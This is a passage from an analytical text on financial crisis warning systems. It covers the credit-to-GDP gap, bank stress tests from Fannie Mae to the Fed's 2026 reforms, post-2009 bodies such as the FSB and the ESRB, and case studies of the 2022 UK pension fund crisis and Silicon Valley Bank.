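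The choice of house-price index also made a large difference. The United States crossed both thresholds as early as 2001 with an index covering ten large cities, but only in 2005 with the federal housing regulator's national index. If Borio and Drehmann had required property prices to be 25 percent above trend, which gave fewer false alarms before 2003, the indicator would have caught just one of the 14 countries.

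In 2009, the IMF back-tested its new framework for advanced economies on data available in 2006. The framework showed a high risk of crisis in 2007 in the United States, Britain and Iceland. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office noted that this result was less impressive than it looked, because staff had developed the framework with hindsight.

A back-test that uses only old data can still benefit from hindsight in its choice of indicators. By 2009 it was clear that highly leveraged banks and overpriced houses were central to the crisis, so a designer would naturally include measures of both and weight them heavily. The same designer in 2006 might have concentrated on trade deficits. A back-test like the IMF's shows that the necessary figures existed, but it provides much weaker evidence about whether anyone would have picked them out.

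The credit gap is a better example of foresight, because Borio and Lowe published it, with thresholds, five years before the crisis. The case for property prices is less clear, because Borio and Lowe said in 2002 that they wanted to include them, but Borio and Drehmann added them after American house prices had fallen.

A VoxEU column (2012) reported three-year-ahead model forecasts for advanced economies, made without later data, in which the average risk of a banking crisis rose steadily. *Banking crises and recessions*, from the Bank of England, describes a model that indicated a raised risk in Britain in the mid-to-late 2000s, higher than in many other advanced economies. But the model probably detected the 2009 recession no sooner than existing forecasting methods, and some of its estimated relationships seem to have changed after 2005.

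Researchers have since confirmed that credit and asset prices are most informative together. *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022) reports that a crisis became substantially more likely when household credit and house prices had both grown quickly, or when business credit and share prices had both done so.

### Objections to the gap

A correct signal can come too early to be of much use. Spain's gap passed 10 points in 1999 and stayed above that level, but Spain did not need European loans to rescue its banks until 2012. For most of that time, a Spanish official could reasonably have called the signal a false alarm. Australia's gap passed 10 points in 2004 and reached 17 in 2007. The Basel Committee counted no crisis there afterwards, but the signal was correct under Borio and Drehmann's broader definition, because the Australian government stepped in to support the banks.

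Critics have concentrated on the trend, because nobody in the middle of a boom can be sure whether credit has moved to a permanently higher level or will fall back, and later data can considerably change the estimated trend for earlier years. Defenders usually reply that officials don't have the revised trend when they make decisions, so a fair test uses only the one-sided trend, which is estimated from data up to that point. They add that this version has predicted crises reasonably well.

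This reply doesn't address how a long boom raises the trend itself. Britain's trend rose by nearly 30 points between the end of 2003 and mid-2009. When lending later slowed, credit fell below this inflated trend. Credit could then grow quickly for years before the gap became positive again. The indicator is therefore least sensitive in the years after a large boom, when debts may still be high.

The gap can also mislead in a downturn, because the ratio rises when GDP falls. Britain's gap jumped from 19.3 to 23.8 points in the first quarter of 2009. Falling GDP accounted for about 25% of the rise in the ratio over those three months, and further growth in recorded credit accounted for the rest. An authority that followed the guide would have kept the buffer at its maximum when banks most needed to use it. The Basel Committee recognised this, and told authorities to release the buffer promptly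 on other evidence, such as bank losses and signs of stress in financial markets.

Fixed thresholds suit some countries better than others. A gap of 10 percentage points means credit is about 7 percent above trend in a country whose trend is 150 percent of GDP, but a third above trend where the trend is 30 percent. Credit in a poorer country can therefore grow much faster, relative to its existing size, before the gap reaches the threshold. The Committee's analysts looked for a relationship between income per person and the right threshold but found none.

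The economist James Hamilton argued in 2018 that nobody should use the Hodrick-Prescott filter, because it can create patterns that are not in the data. He proposed forecasting each value from values several years earlier and treating the forecast error as the gap. Mathias Drehmann and James Yetman of the BIS found that the Hodrick-Prescott gap predicted crises better than Hamilton's. *Measuring the Credit Gap* replied that their test was unfair to Hamilton's method, because the first American forecast had to estimate five coefficients from only 18 overlapping observations, whereas Hamilton had recommended using the full sample. But an official in 1980 could not have used data from later decades, so a full-sample test would not meet the real-time condition that made the original tests convincing. The objection to the short sample is still fair, and it applies to any country that has only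 recently begun to collect its data.

SEACEN's *Credit Cycles and the Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2018), a study by an association of Asian central banks, calculated past buffers for eight economies and found that they depended on the choice of both credit measure and filter.

*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a BIS paper, accepts that many of the criticisms of the gap as a guide for setting the buffer have merit. Its main defence is that some critics misunderstand the guide's purpose. The buffer is meant to protect banks from the results of a credit boom, not to smooth the business cycle, and across many countries the gap has been a robust single indicator of growing vulnerability. This is a reasonable defence of using the gap as a starting point, but it would not justify setting the buffer by the gap alone.

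### The Data Gaps Initiative

The Basel Committee recommended a broad measure of credit but used narrower ones in its own calculations. For Britain it counted only sterling lending by banks and building societies, and for several other countries little more than bank loans. These measures largely left out lending by other firms, although it had grown quickly before the crisis.

In 2009 the G20 asked the IMF and the Financial Stability Board to identify what information had been missing. Their report, *The Financial Crisis and Information Gaps*, made 20 recommendations, and the programme to carry them out became known as the G20 Data Gaps Initiative. A second phase began in 2015. A third began in 2022 and covered newer subjects such as climate change, digital money and the distribution of household wealth.

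The initiative made several parts of the system easier to see. Supervisors of the world's largest banks began reporting those banks' main exposures and funding sources on a common template, through a BIS data hub that opened in 2013. Officials can now check whether several large banks have lent heavily to the same firm or depend on the same lenders, which an inspector of a single bank could not do. Countries also improved their statistics on property prices, credit default swaps, cross-border lending and the holders of securities. Such figures would have helped to answer the questions Clark and Davies put to the Forum in 2003 about who had taken on the banks' credit risk. In 2013 the BIS also began publishing long series of total private credit for 40 economies, which made it easier to calculate the gap the way the Committee had intended.

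These improvements have limits. Only the participating authorities receive the confidential figures on individual banks, so outside critics cannot use them to challenge an official view. Agreeing on definitions across countries also took years, and finance kept changing in the meantime. Lamdany and colleagues also did not think that missing data were the main reason for the IMF's failure.

### How countries set the buffer now

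European Union rules still include the gap between credit and its trend. The banking directive requires national authorities to calculate a buffer guide. The part of the directive that covers the buffer, *Title VII Prudential Supervision*, allows the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU's macroprudential oversight body, to recommend how to measure the gap. The Board also advises authorities to look at other indicators, including property prices, debt burdens and the strength of banks' balance sheets.

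Many authorities now set the buffer without waiting for the gap to widen. At the end of 2025 the rate was 2.5 percent in Norway, 2 percent in Britain and Sweden, 1 percent in France, 0.75 percent in Germany and 0.5 percent in Spain, which planned to raise it to 1 percent in October 2026. It was zero in the United States. Credit was below its long-run trend in all of these countries, so the Basel formula alone would have given a rate of zero in each.

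Many of these authorities have adopted a positive neutral rate, a buffer that banks hold even when risks are neither high nor low. The pandemic made this approach more popular. In March 2020 the Bank of England could cut its buffer from 1 percent to zero to support lending, but many other countries had no buffer to release because no credit boom had prompted them to build one. With a positive neutral rate, authorities no longer need to rely on the gap to decide when to start building a buffer. The drawback is that banks hold the extra capital even in years when nothing goes wrong.

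## Stress tests and what they leave out

The credit-to-GDP gap can show that debts are building up, but not whether banks could bear the losses if borrowers stopped paying. Supervisors use stress tests to estimate this. Large banks had run them on parts of their own business for years before the crisis, and the IMF had used them in its FSAP examinations. Since 2009 supervisors have relied on them much more heavily and have published results for named banks.

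### From a scenario to a capital requirement

To run a stress test, a supervisor first writes a scenario. For its 2026 test of 32 large banks, the Federal Reserve assumed that American unemployment would rise to 10 percent, house prices would fall by roughly 30 percent and commercial property prices by 39 percent, according to Particle.news' *Fed Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Scenarios, Freezes Capital Buffers Until 2027*. Its staff then use statistical models to estimate how much each bank would lose on its loans and securities in such a recession, and how much it would earn. They add the income to the bank's capital, subtract the losses, and compare the result with a pass mark.

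Suppose a bank has capital of 10 and risk-weighted assets of 100, so its capital ratio is 10 percent. In the scenario it earns 2 and loses 6. That leaves capital of 6, and a ratio of 6 percent if its risk-weighted assets stay the same. The American minimum is 4.5 percent, so the bank passes.

But the recession hits other banks too, and some of them sell bonds to pay off debt. The price of those bonds falls, and our bank loses another 2 on the ones it holds. Its ratio is now 4 percent, below the minimum. It would have needed capital of 10.5 at the start to survive both rounds of losses. As with the ten identical banks, a supervisor who looked at this bank alone would miss the second loss.

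Most early tests stopped after the first round of losses. A supervisor can calculate those from one bank's records, whereas the second round depends on what all the other banks own, what they would sell and how far prices would drop. The supervisor can partly make up for the omission by assuming a bigger fall in bond prices, but the size of that fall is a guess, and the test still does not show whose sales would cause it.

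A stress test's result also needs to have a consequence. In the United States, it has set part of each large bank's capital requirement since 2020, through the stress capital buffer. In the speech *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2025) explains that the buffer equals the projected fall in the bank's capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends. The buffer is at least 2.5 percent, and the most systemically important banks also have a surcharge, as American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* reported.

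In the example, the first round lowers the ratio by 4 points. If planned dividends take another 0.5 points, the buffer is 4.5 percent and the bank must hold 9 percent in total, which it does. If the supervisor also counted the forced sales, the ratio would fall by 6 points and the requirement would be 11 percent, so the bank would have to raise money or shrink.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The United States had tied a capital requirement to a stress test once before, for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders or guarantee them. By mid-2008 the two companies owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. In 1992 Congress created a supervisor for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and ordered it to develop the test. The test took almost a decade to develop and came into force in 2002. That year, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and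 two co-authors concluded that the risk of insolvency for companies meeting its standard was "effectively zero".

By their reported figures, both companies met the standard in all 24 quarters in which it applied, usually by a wide margin. Fannie Mae's corrected accounts later showed that it had barely met the standard in 2003. In September 2008 the government took control of both companies as insolvent, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

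In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. To separate faults in the model from faults in the scenario, they first ran OFHEO's model with the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred. The model still predicted that only about 0.5 percent of the loans would default over two years. The actual figure was around 2 percent at the end of 2007 and 2.5 percent in 2008.

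OFHEO had estimated the model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. In data from before 2000, people who borrowed more than 90 percent of their home's price were about four times as likely to default as people who borrowed less than 60 percent. In data for 2001–08, they were sixteen times as likely. When Frame and colleagues re-estimated the same model every quarter, its errors after 2006 fell by about half. The forecasts improved further when they added borrowers' credit scores, local unemployment and whether the lender had fully documented the loan.

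The scenario was too mild as well. OFHEO assumed house prices would follow their path in Texas and three neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993, falling 11 percent from peak to trough. After 2006, prices fell 18 percent nationally. The scenario also had prices rising for the first two and a half years, just when the risk of default on a new mortgage grows.

With an updated and extended model, the test would have shown a capital shortage about a year before the companies failed. If it had also used the actual fall in house prices, it would have shown a shortage at the end of 2006, but that result is less meaningful because nobody knew then how far prices would fall. Hindsight may also have influenced the choice of extra variables, since Frame and colleagues knew which loans had gone bad. But re-estimating the original model would have required only the companies' recent loan records, which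 their supervisor could have requested.

A better model would still have missed much of the danger, because the test covered only mortgages the companies already held. Loans made in 2007 and 2008 caused most of the damage. In the 1990s, the test's designers at OFHEO had considered including future business but decided against it, since they would have had to guess how much the companies would lend and to whom. This omission is serious for any danger that builds up over time, because a test of current holdings assumes that the build-up has stopped.

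### Iceland in 2008

Iceland's authorities tested their banks a few months before the banking system collapsed. The Central Bank of Iceland (2008) called the largest banks "robust" and cited stress tests in support. The national supervisor then used figures for the end of June to test the banks against simultaneous losses on shares, bonds and the currency, along with a rise in bad loans. The Central Bank of Iceland recorded that all four of the largest banks stayed above the pass mark of 8 percent. Early in October, the authorities took over three of the four, which together made up nearly nine-tenths of the banking system.

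IMF staff were more cautious than in 2007. They visited in June and July 2008 and dated their updated assessment 19 August. The IMF's *Iceland* (2008) noted that the banks' capital was above the minimum but below its average of the past five years, and might be inadequate given the turmoil in world markets. It added that the banks' liquidity looked high but depended more than before on borrowing from central banks.

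The Icelandic supervisor's stress test covered only shocks to the value of the banks' assets, but the banks collapsed because they could no longer renew their foreign borrowing. A bank can pass a capital test and still run out of cash within days, as had already happened to Northern Rock in Britain.

The IMF's caution did little to help. Its Executive Board finished discussing the reports on 10 September, less than a month before the collapse, but the IMF did not publish them until 8 December, according to the Central Bank of Iceland's *The International Monetary Fund publishes reports on Iceland* (2008). Depositors and lenders abroad had seen the supervisor's reassuring results but could not read the IMF's doubts until after the banks had failed.

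### One test that investors believed

In February 2009 investors distrusted nearly all large American banks because outsiders could not tell how much the banks would lose on mortgages. The US authorities began to test the 19 largest, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. More than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists took part (Bernanke 2009, *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*). They examined the banks' own data and assumptions, estimated losses in a recession deeper than forecasters expected, and published the result for each bank in May.

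Ten of the 19 banks had to raise a total of $75 billion. Nine raised the money from private sources within six months. Bank shares recovered after the announcement, and the cost of insuring against a large bank's default returned to its level before the worst of the crisis, though lending took longer to recover.

The first European tests went much worse. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors published one in July 2010, and its successor, the European Banking Authority, published another a year later.

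| | United States, May 2009 | Europe, July 2010 | Europe, July 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 19 | 91 | 90 |
| Banks found short of capital | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Total shortage | $75 billion | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion |
| Public money for banks that could not raise capital | Offered in advance by the US Treasury | Left to each government | Left to each government |
| What happened next | Nine of the ten raised the money privately | Ireland needed an international rescue in November, largely because of its banks | Dexia, which had passed, needed a rescue in October |

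Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed the 2010 stress test. Dexia, a Belgian and French bank, passed comfortably in 2011, less than three months before its rescue. Investors worried most that Greece or another euro-area government might default, but neither year's scenario included a default. In 2010 the supervisors counted falls in government bond prices only for bonds that banks held for trading, and banks intended to keep most of their bonds until they matured. Dexia also depended on short-term borrowing to finance long-term assets, a weakness that a test of capital does not measure.

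Disclosure alone did not make a stress test credible. In 2011 the European Banking Authority published each bank's holdings of government debt in detail, which let analysts calculate the losses from a Greek default themselves and see how lenient the official scenario was.

An American bank that could not raise the required capital privately could get it from the Treasury, under a programme Congress had already funded. Frame and colleagues consider this backstop critical to the test's success. It probably also made it easier for supervisors to choose a severe scenario. A supervisor who finds a large shortfall with no money to fill it may start a run on the bank, and so has a reason to choose a mild one. European supervisors were in this position, and Ireland's government, which had guaranteed its banks' debts in 2008, was itself losing the ability to borrow.

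It is hard to say how much the American test contributed to the recovery in confidence, because the government was also guaranteeing bank funding at the time and the Federal Reserve was supporting markets in other ways. The loss estimates may have reassured investors less than the sign that the government would not let any of the 19 banks fail. Barr, who worked at the Treasury in 2009 and has reason to view the test favorably, accepts that the public backing played a big role.

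### Testing a whole system

The Bank of England has gone furthest towards including the second round of losses. In June 2023 it launched the system-wide exploratory scenario, which Bank of England (2024) describes as the first exercise of its kind in the world. FIN's *BoE publishes system-wide stress test results* (2024) reported that about 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers. A test of banks alone would have left out most of these participants.

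The Bank of England imagined a sudden, sharp fall in the prices of British government and company bonds, along with the default of a hedge fund. The scenario drew partly on the crisis of autumn 2022, according to Central Banking's *Bank of England launches system-wide stress-test scenario*. In that crisis, pension funds that had borrowed against government bonds had to sell them to meet demands for cash. Their sales pushed prices down and led to further demands, until the Bank started buying the bonds.

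The exercise had two rounds. In the first, each firm told the Bank how the scenario would affect it and what it would do in response. The Bank then ran a second round based on the behaviour and interactions it had seen in the first, as the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario* explains. This allowed it to find plans that conflict. A fund might intend to borrow from its bank while the bank intends to lend less. (A company that expects to replace a failed AI supplier could be wrong in the same way, if all its competitors plan to switch to the same rival.)

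The Bank published its findings in November 2024. Markets and firms proved fairly resilient in the scenario, but firms other than banks had overestimated how easily they could get cash, according to the Hedge Fund Law Report's *Bank of England's First System-Wide Exploratory Scenario Involved Hedge Fund Default*. Under somewhat different assumptions, this mistake could have made the shock worse. In the speech *The SWES*, Bank official Foulger (2024) repeated Crockett's point from 2000 that individually sensible reactions can together cause harm, but the Bank could now identify the firms and markets involved.

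These findings depend on firms' predictions of what they would do. A fund manager may be calmer answering a questionnaire than facing a real demand for cash, and has some reason to tell a central bank that they would act prudently. The exercise also took about 17 months, which is too slow for checking a fast-growing danger. It had no pass mark and set no capital requirement. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee still found it useful enough to welcome regular updates, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2024. The Bank has since begun a second exercise, this one on private markets.

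The Federal Reserve has also explored risks other than its usual recession, including high inflation in a stagnant economy and the failure of large trading partners outside banking. These extra scenarios have not affected any bank's capital requirement. Different scenarios expose different weaknesses. A standard recession scenario usually has interest rates falling, for example, but rising rates helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

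### Should banks see the models?

Once a stress test sets a legal requirement, banks have good reason to ask how it works. In December 2024, American bank associations sued the Federal Reserve, arguing that it should publish its models and scenarios and let the public comment on them. The Federal Reserve Board had just announced its own changes, and it published detailed proposals for comment in October 2025.

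Governor Christopher Waller supported the proposals in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), arguing that they would make the process more accountable, build confidence in its fairness and bring in comments that could improve the models. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, complained that the programme had long had little transparency, no meaningful way to appeal and unreasonable swings in its results from year to year (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). These swings make it harder for banks to plan their lending and dividends, because they don't know next year's requirement.

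Barr voted against the proposals. He had already pointed out that the Federal Reserve tells banks a good deal about its methods, and compared full disclosure to handing out exam questions in advance. In the late 2010s, some banks bought cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. These "macro hedges" reduced the banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. They would have given little real protection, because they would have become too expensive to renew as a recession approached.

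This example does not settle the matter, because the banks used macro hedges to improve their results without seeing the full models. Supervisors also eventually stopped this, which supports a reply quoted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, that examiners can watch for suspicious changes in a bank's portfolio. But the hedges show that banks will spend money to improve a test result without becoming safer, and if they had the full models, they would know exactly where to spend it.

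A bigger concern for systemic risk is that published models could make banks more alike. If a model underestimates the losses on one kind of asset, every bank can see that this asset requires too little capital, and many may buy it. They would then resemble the ten banks that all held the same mortgage bond, each of which looked sound to an examiner.

Barr also expects the models to become outdated. The Federal Reserve would have to consult the public before each major change, and banks would object only to changes that raised their requirements. He cites Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as a precedent. The law required OFHEO to publish its entire model, and Frame and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason it never updated the estimates. The publication requirement cannot be the whole explanation, since OFHEO made technical amendments to the rule in December 2006.

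The same case also weakens the argument that outside scrutiny improves a model. Anyone could check OFHEO's model, yet it was not corrected in time. The companies had no incentive to point out that it underestimated their losses. Publishing models would probably work better if independent researchers also had detailed data on the banks' loans, but much of that data is confidential.

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve Board froze stress capital buffers at their existing levels until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models. The 2026 test therefore had no effect on the requirements. Barr objected that the tests were already beginning to stagnate (Barr, 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*). The Federal Reserve (2026) projected that banks would lose more than $708 billion but that their combined capital ratio would fall by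 only 1.6 percentage points. That was the smallest decline since the 2020 reform (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*).

A small decline could mean that the banks have become safer or that the models have become too optimistic. The banks' main capital ratio has risen from about 5 percent to 12 percent or more since the crisis, and the assumed fall in house prices was well above the actual fall of 18 percent reported by Frame and colleagues. But Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also passed easily, so a large margin is weak evidence of safety unless the loss estimates are sound.

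The Board adopted the final rules at the end of September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr against (Federal Reserve voting record, 2026). It will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. From 2028 it will base each bank's buffer on the average of the bank's last two results. Bao, writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the Board expects the averaging to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level.

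Averaging stress test results over two years makes planning easier for banks but delays the response to new risks. If a bank takes more risk and its projected fall in capital rises from 3 percentage points to 5, the calculation will use 4 in the first year. This delay matters most when a bank is changing quickly. According to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*, Adriana Kugler, then a Fed governor, voted for the original proposal but warned that it would bring outdated information into the requirements.

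Barr would rather separate the test from the capital requirement. A fixed rule would set the buffer high enough to keep total capital the same, and supervisors could then vary their scenarios and keep their models private. This would remove much of the banks' incentive to game the test and their legal case for seeing the models. Barr admits that requirements would fit individual banks less well. If a bank's results were alarming, he would have the Board use its existing power to order that bank to hold more capital, though only in exceptional circumstances.

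## How warnings are turned into action since 2009

An alarming stress test makes a bank safer only if somebody then orders the bank to raise capital or take less risk. Before 2008 the Financial Stability Forum discussed many of the right dangers but didn't get anyone to act on them. Governments have since tried to fix this by replacing the Forum with a larger body, making the IMF's financial examinations compulsory for the countries most important to the global financial system, and setting up authorities that can tell others what to do.

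### From Forum to Board

The G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board in London in April 2009, and most of its features address a specific complaint about the Forum. The table compares the two, based mainly on Blustein and Pagliari.

| Weakness of the Forum | What the FSB has instead | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the members were rich countries | Every G20 country belongs | The members chose themselves, and only consult other countries |
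| It listed dangers without ranking them | One committee ranks vulnerabilities four times a year, and another works out a response | The Forum had a group for this too, drawn from similar institutions |
| Unlikely but severe events got little attention | The FSB and the IMF study them in an Early Warning Exercise | The results are confidential |
| Members could refuse to have their own systems examined | Members must accept FSAPs and peer reviews | Reviewers come mostly from other members, whose turn will come |
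| Nobody regularly checked whether members did what they had agreed | A third committee checks, and the FSB reports to the G20 | Each member decides when and how to act |
| It had at most 7.5 staff | It had about two dozen by 2012 | Most are on loan for short periods |

The FSB has members from 24 countries and jurisdictions and consults about 70 others through regional groups, according to the financial news service Mondo Visione. More than 70 people attend its full meetings, compared with about 42 at the Forum's. Draghi, its first chair, set up a smaller steering committee to keep the size manageable, but that committee had 41 members by 2012.

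Twice a year, the IMF and the FSB present the Early Warning Exercise to the full FSB and to the ministers who steer the IMF. The FSB covers the financial sector and the IMF covers the wider economy. The exercise focuses on unlikely but very damaging events, such as the kind Rajan described in 2005 and the Fund's forecasters overlooked. It fixes a real fault by regularly informing ministers of such dangers. But because the results are secret, outsiders cannot count its hits and false alarms as they can with the credit-to-GDP gap.

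The FSB's peer reviews are fairly gentle. Under its 2011 handbook, a small team drafts a report on a member country, normally from questionnaires and without a visit. The team mostly checks whether the country has followed the advice in its last FSAP. It may look at other matters only if the country agrees beforehand, and it gives no grades. Blustein expected members to go easy on one another for the same reason they had been so polite in Frankfurt. But he praised the rule that decisions on these reviews need consensus, though no single country can block what a clear majority supports.

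The FSB's charter creates no legal obligations, and only the member states can impose sanctions. Still, it threatened sanctions against countries that ignored basic standards on cooperation and information sharing. Its first review covered 61 jurisdictions and found two in clear danger of penalties, Venezuela and the fallen Libyan regime. Like the Forum's list of offshore centres, the threat affected countries that no member needed to please.

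### Compulsory examinations

In September 2010 the IMF's Board required the 25 jurisdictions with the most important financial sectors to undergo a stability assessment under the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) at least every five years. It later raised the number to 29, and in 2021 to 47, some of which the Fund assesses only every ten years. An earlier assessment of the United States might have helped to detect the crisis, but its first took place in the autumn of 2009.

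Countries that must undergo an assessment don't have to follow its advice, and the obligation doesn't guarantee that the advice will be frank. *Aspects of IMF Financial Sector Surveillance During the Crisis* (Levine, 2014), a background paper for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, found that the headline messages of the American assessment largely matched the views of the American authorities, although the Fund openly criticised them on other points. In six of the compulsory assessments, the technical work was generally sound, but some advice did not fit the country and some important themes were missing.

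Levine credited the Fund with warning early in 2008 that large financial institutions might be insolvent, when several governments had not faced the problem. His main criticism was that the Fund blamed markets too much and regulators too little for the crisis, and so kept recommending more resources and power for supervisors without asking what would make supervisors use them.

The IEO's 2019 evaluation of the Fund's financial surveillance found that it had improved substantially since the crisis but was uneven in quality. Country reviews still did not always make good use of FSAP findings, the fault that had mattered in Switzerland in 2007. The compulsory assessments also took up much of the Fund's scarce financial expertise, leaving less for countries not on the list. The evaluators wanted the Fund to allocate its examinations more flexibly, according to risk. That would be more efficient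 but would also restore some of the discretion that had allowed the United States to avoid an examination.

### Three ways to give a warning force

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which began work in 2011, issues warnings and recommendations but cannot force anyone to act on them. The addressee, usually a government or a national regulator, must either follow a recommendation or explain in writing why it has not. The ESRB can also publish a recommendation, and a finance minister who ignores it then has to defend the decision in public.

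Germany shows how this works and how long it takes. In September 2019 the ESRB warned the German government about rising house prices and the lack of legal limits on how much households could borrow relative to their income. It followed this with a formal recommendation in December 2021. A month later, the German regulator announced two extra capital requirements for banks, one of them specifically for housing loans, and gave the banks until February 2023 to meet them. German house prices peaked in mid-2022, before that deadline. The ESRB may well have contributed to the regulator's decision, but banks did not have to hold the extra capital until more than three years after the warning.

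The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which got its full legal powers in 2013, is stronger. It can make recommendations to anyone, and the two main financial regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, must comply or explain why not. The Committee can also order these regulators to use tools that Parliament has approved, including limits on mortgage lending and on banks' leverage.

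The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee seldom needs to direct regulators to act. In June 2014 it recommended that lenders make no more than 15 percent of their new mortgages at 4.5 times the borrower's income or above, and the regulators put the limit in place that year. A recommendation probably works better when everyone knows that a direction could follow. Mervyn King had complained that the Bank could only warn about risks or deal with banks that had already failed, and the Committee's powers answer much of that complaint.

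The US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its voting members include the heads of the main regulators. By a two-thirds vote, the Council can designate a nonbank firm as systemically important, which puts the firm under Federal Reserve supervision. This power addresses the gap that had left Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG without a supervisor who assessed the danger they posed to everyone else.

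The Council designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential Financial in 2013 and MetLife in 2014. GE Capital then sold more than half its assets, and the Council released it in 2016. MetLife sued, and a federal judge cancelled its designation in March 2016, partly because the Council had not considered what it would cost the company. The Council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential, the last of the four, in 2018.

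GE Capital's case shows that designation can make a firm less dangerous. But because designation singles out one company, that company has a strong reason to fight it, and the Council must prove its case about an event that has not happened. A rule for all mortgage lenders gives no lender quite the same reason to object, but it does little about a danger concentrated in one firm.

In 2020, the economists Rochelle Edge and Nellie Liang compared national financial stability committees. Countries whose committees had stronger powers were more likely to have raised the countercyclical capital buffer. Edge and Liang suggested that some governments may have set up weak committees mainly to look as if they were dealing with risks to financial stability. The comparison cannot show that stronger powers led countries to raise the buffer, because governments that want to restrain credit may also be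 more likely to set up strong committees.

### Pension funds in September 2022

Many British pension schemes promise fixed payments decades ahead. When interest rates fall, they need more money today to cover those promises. To protect themselves, schemes buy long-term government bonds, which gain value when rates fall, and often borrow to buy more of them. This is called liability-driven investment.

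Suppose a fund owns long-term bonds worth 100, paid for with 40 of its own money and 60 of loans. If bond yields rise by one percentage point, the bonds lose about a fifth of their value. The fund's own stake drops from 40 to about 20, and its lenders ask for more collateral. If yields rise by two points, the stake is gone. Before that happens, the fund must get cash from its pension schemes or sell bonds, and selling bonds pushes yields even higher.

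On 23 September 2022, the British government announced large unfunded tax cuts. Within days, yields on 30-year government bonds rose by well over one percentage point, and funds were forced to sell bonds. On 28 September the Bank of England promised to buy bonds. It bought £19.3 billion worth over the next two and a half weeks, and the forced selling stopped. The Bank later studied this kind of selling in its system-wide scenario.

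The Bank had examined this danger in its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2018. Staff considered how a sudden rise of one percentage point in interest rates would affect pension funds and other investors that had borrowed, and judged that they had enough liquid assets to meet the demands for cash. The Pensions Regulator surveyed large schemes the following year. The Bank therefore chose the right risk to watch and collected at least some data, but it misinterpreted the data because its scenario was too mild.

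There is a fair defence of the scenario. Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in October 2022 that the four-day rise in yields was more than twice as large as any since 2000. Pension trustees told in 2018 to prepare for such a move would have asked why. (A hospital that has tested how it would manage without its AI systems for a day is in a similar position, since the test says little about a month.)

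The last step failed too. The Financial Policy Committee could direct the two main financial regulators, but pension schemes answered to the Pensions Regulator, which had no duty to protect financial stability. Many of the funds were legally based in Ireland and Luxembourg, and nobody required the funds to hold a minimum buffer until after the crisis. In March 2023 the Committee recommended that they be able to withstand a rise in gilt yields of at least 2.5 percentage points, and in April 2024 the Irish and Luxembourg authorities set a minimum of 3 points. Officials could have learned in 2018 everything they needed to know for either step, but they would have had to assume a larger rise in yields, and someone would have needed the authority to impose the requirement.

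### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups in California, grew from $71 billion of assets in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured because the accounts exceeded the insurance limit. On 9 March 2023, after the bank announced a loss and a plan to raise capital, customers withdrew over $40 billion. By the next morning they had asked to withdraw another $100 billion, and regulators closed the bank.

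Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of what its supervisors had done, along with many confidential documents.

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Told the bank to fix six weaknesses in how it managed liquidity |
| May 2022 | Reported three serious faults in its governance and risk management |
| August 2022 | Lowered its management rating and began preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement in which the bank would commit to improvements |
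| November 2022 | Criticised how it measured the risk from interest rates |
| March 2023 | Were still preparing the agreement when the bank failed |

By then the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had found real weaknesses and told management about them, but did not make the bank correct them in time. They also underestimated some of these weaknesses. For example, they continued to rate the bank's liquidity as satisfactory while asking it to fix its liquidity planning.

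Barr partly blamed a change of policy. A 2018 law and the Federal Reserve's own rules had relaxed requirements for banks of this size, and supervisors told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Randal Quarles, who led supervision from 2017 to 2021, disputed this. Bowman complained that Barr's review was the work of one Board member and was too limited. An institution's review of itself deserves some suspicion, and Barr favoured stricter rules before he wrote it. But the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, also found in a separate review that supervisors had been too slow to escalate.

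Since 1991, American law has tried to prevent such delays by requiring supervisors to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls through set levels. Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital never fell that far, because accounting rules allowed it to leave out most of the losses on its bonds. An automatic rule can overcome a supervisor's hesitation only if it is tied to the right measure. In 2011, the Government Accountability Office had recommended that regulators consider additional triggers that did not depend on capital.

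The Federal Reserve already had the legal authority to restrict the bank's growth, so giving supervisors more power, the Fund's usual remedy after 2008, would have made little difference here.

### Why officials wait

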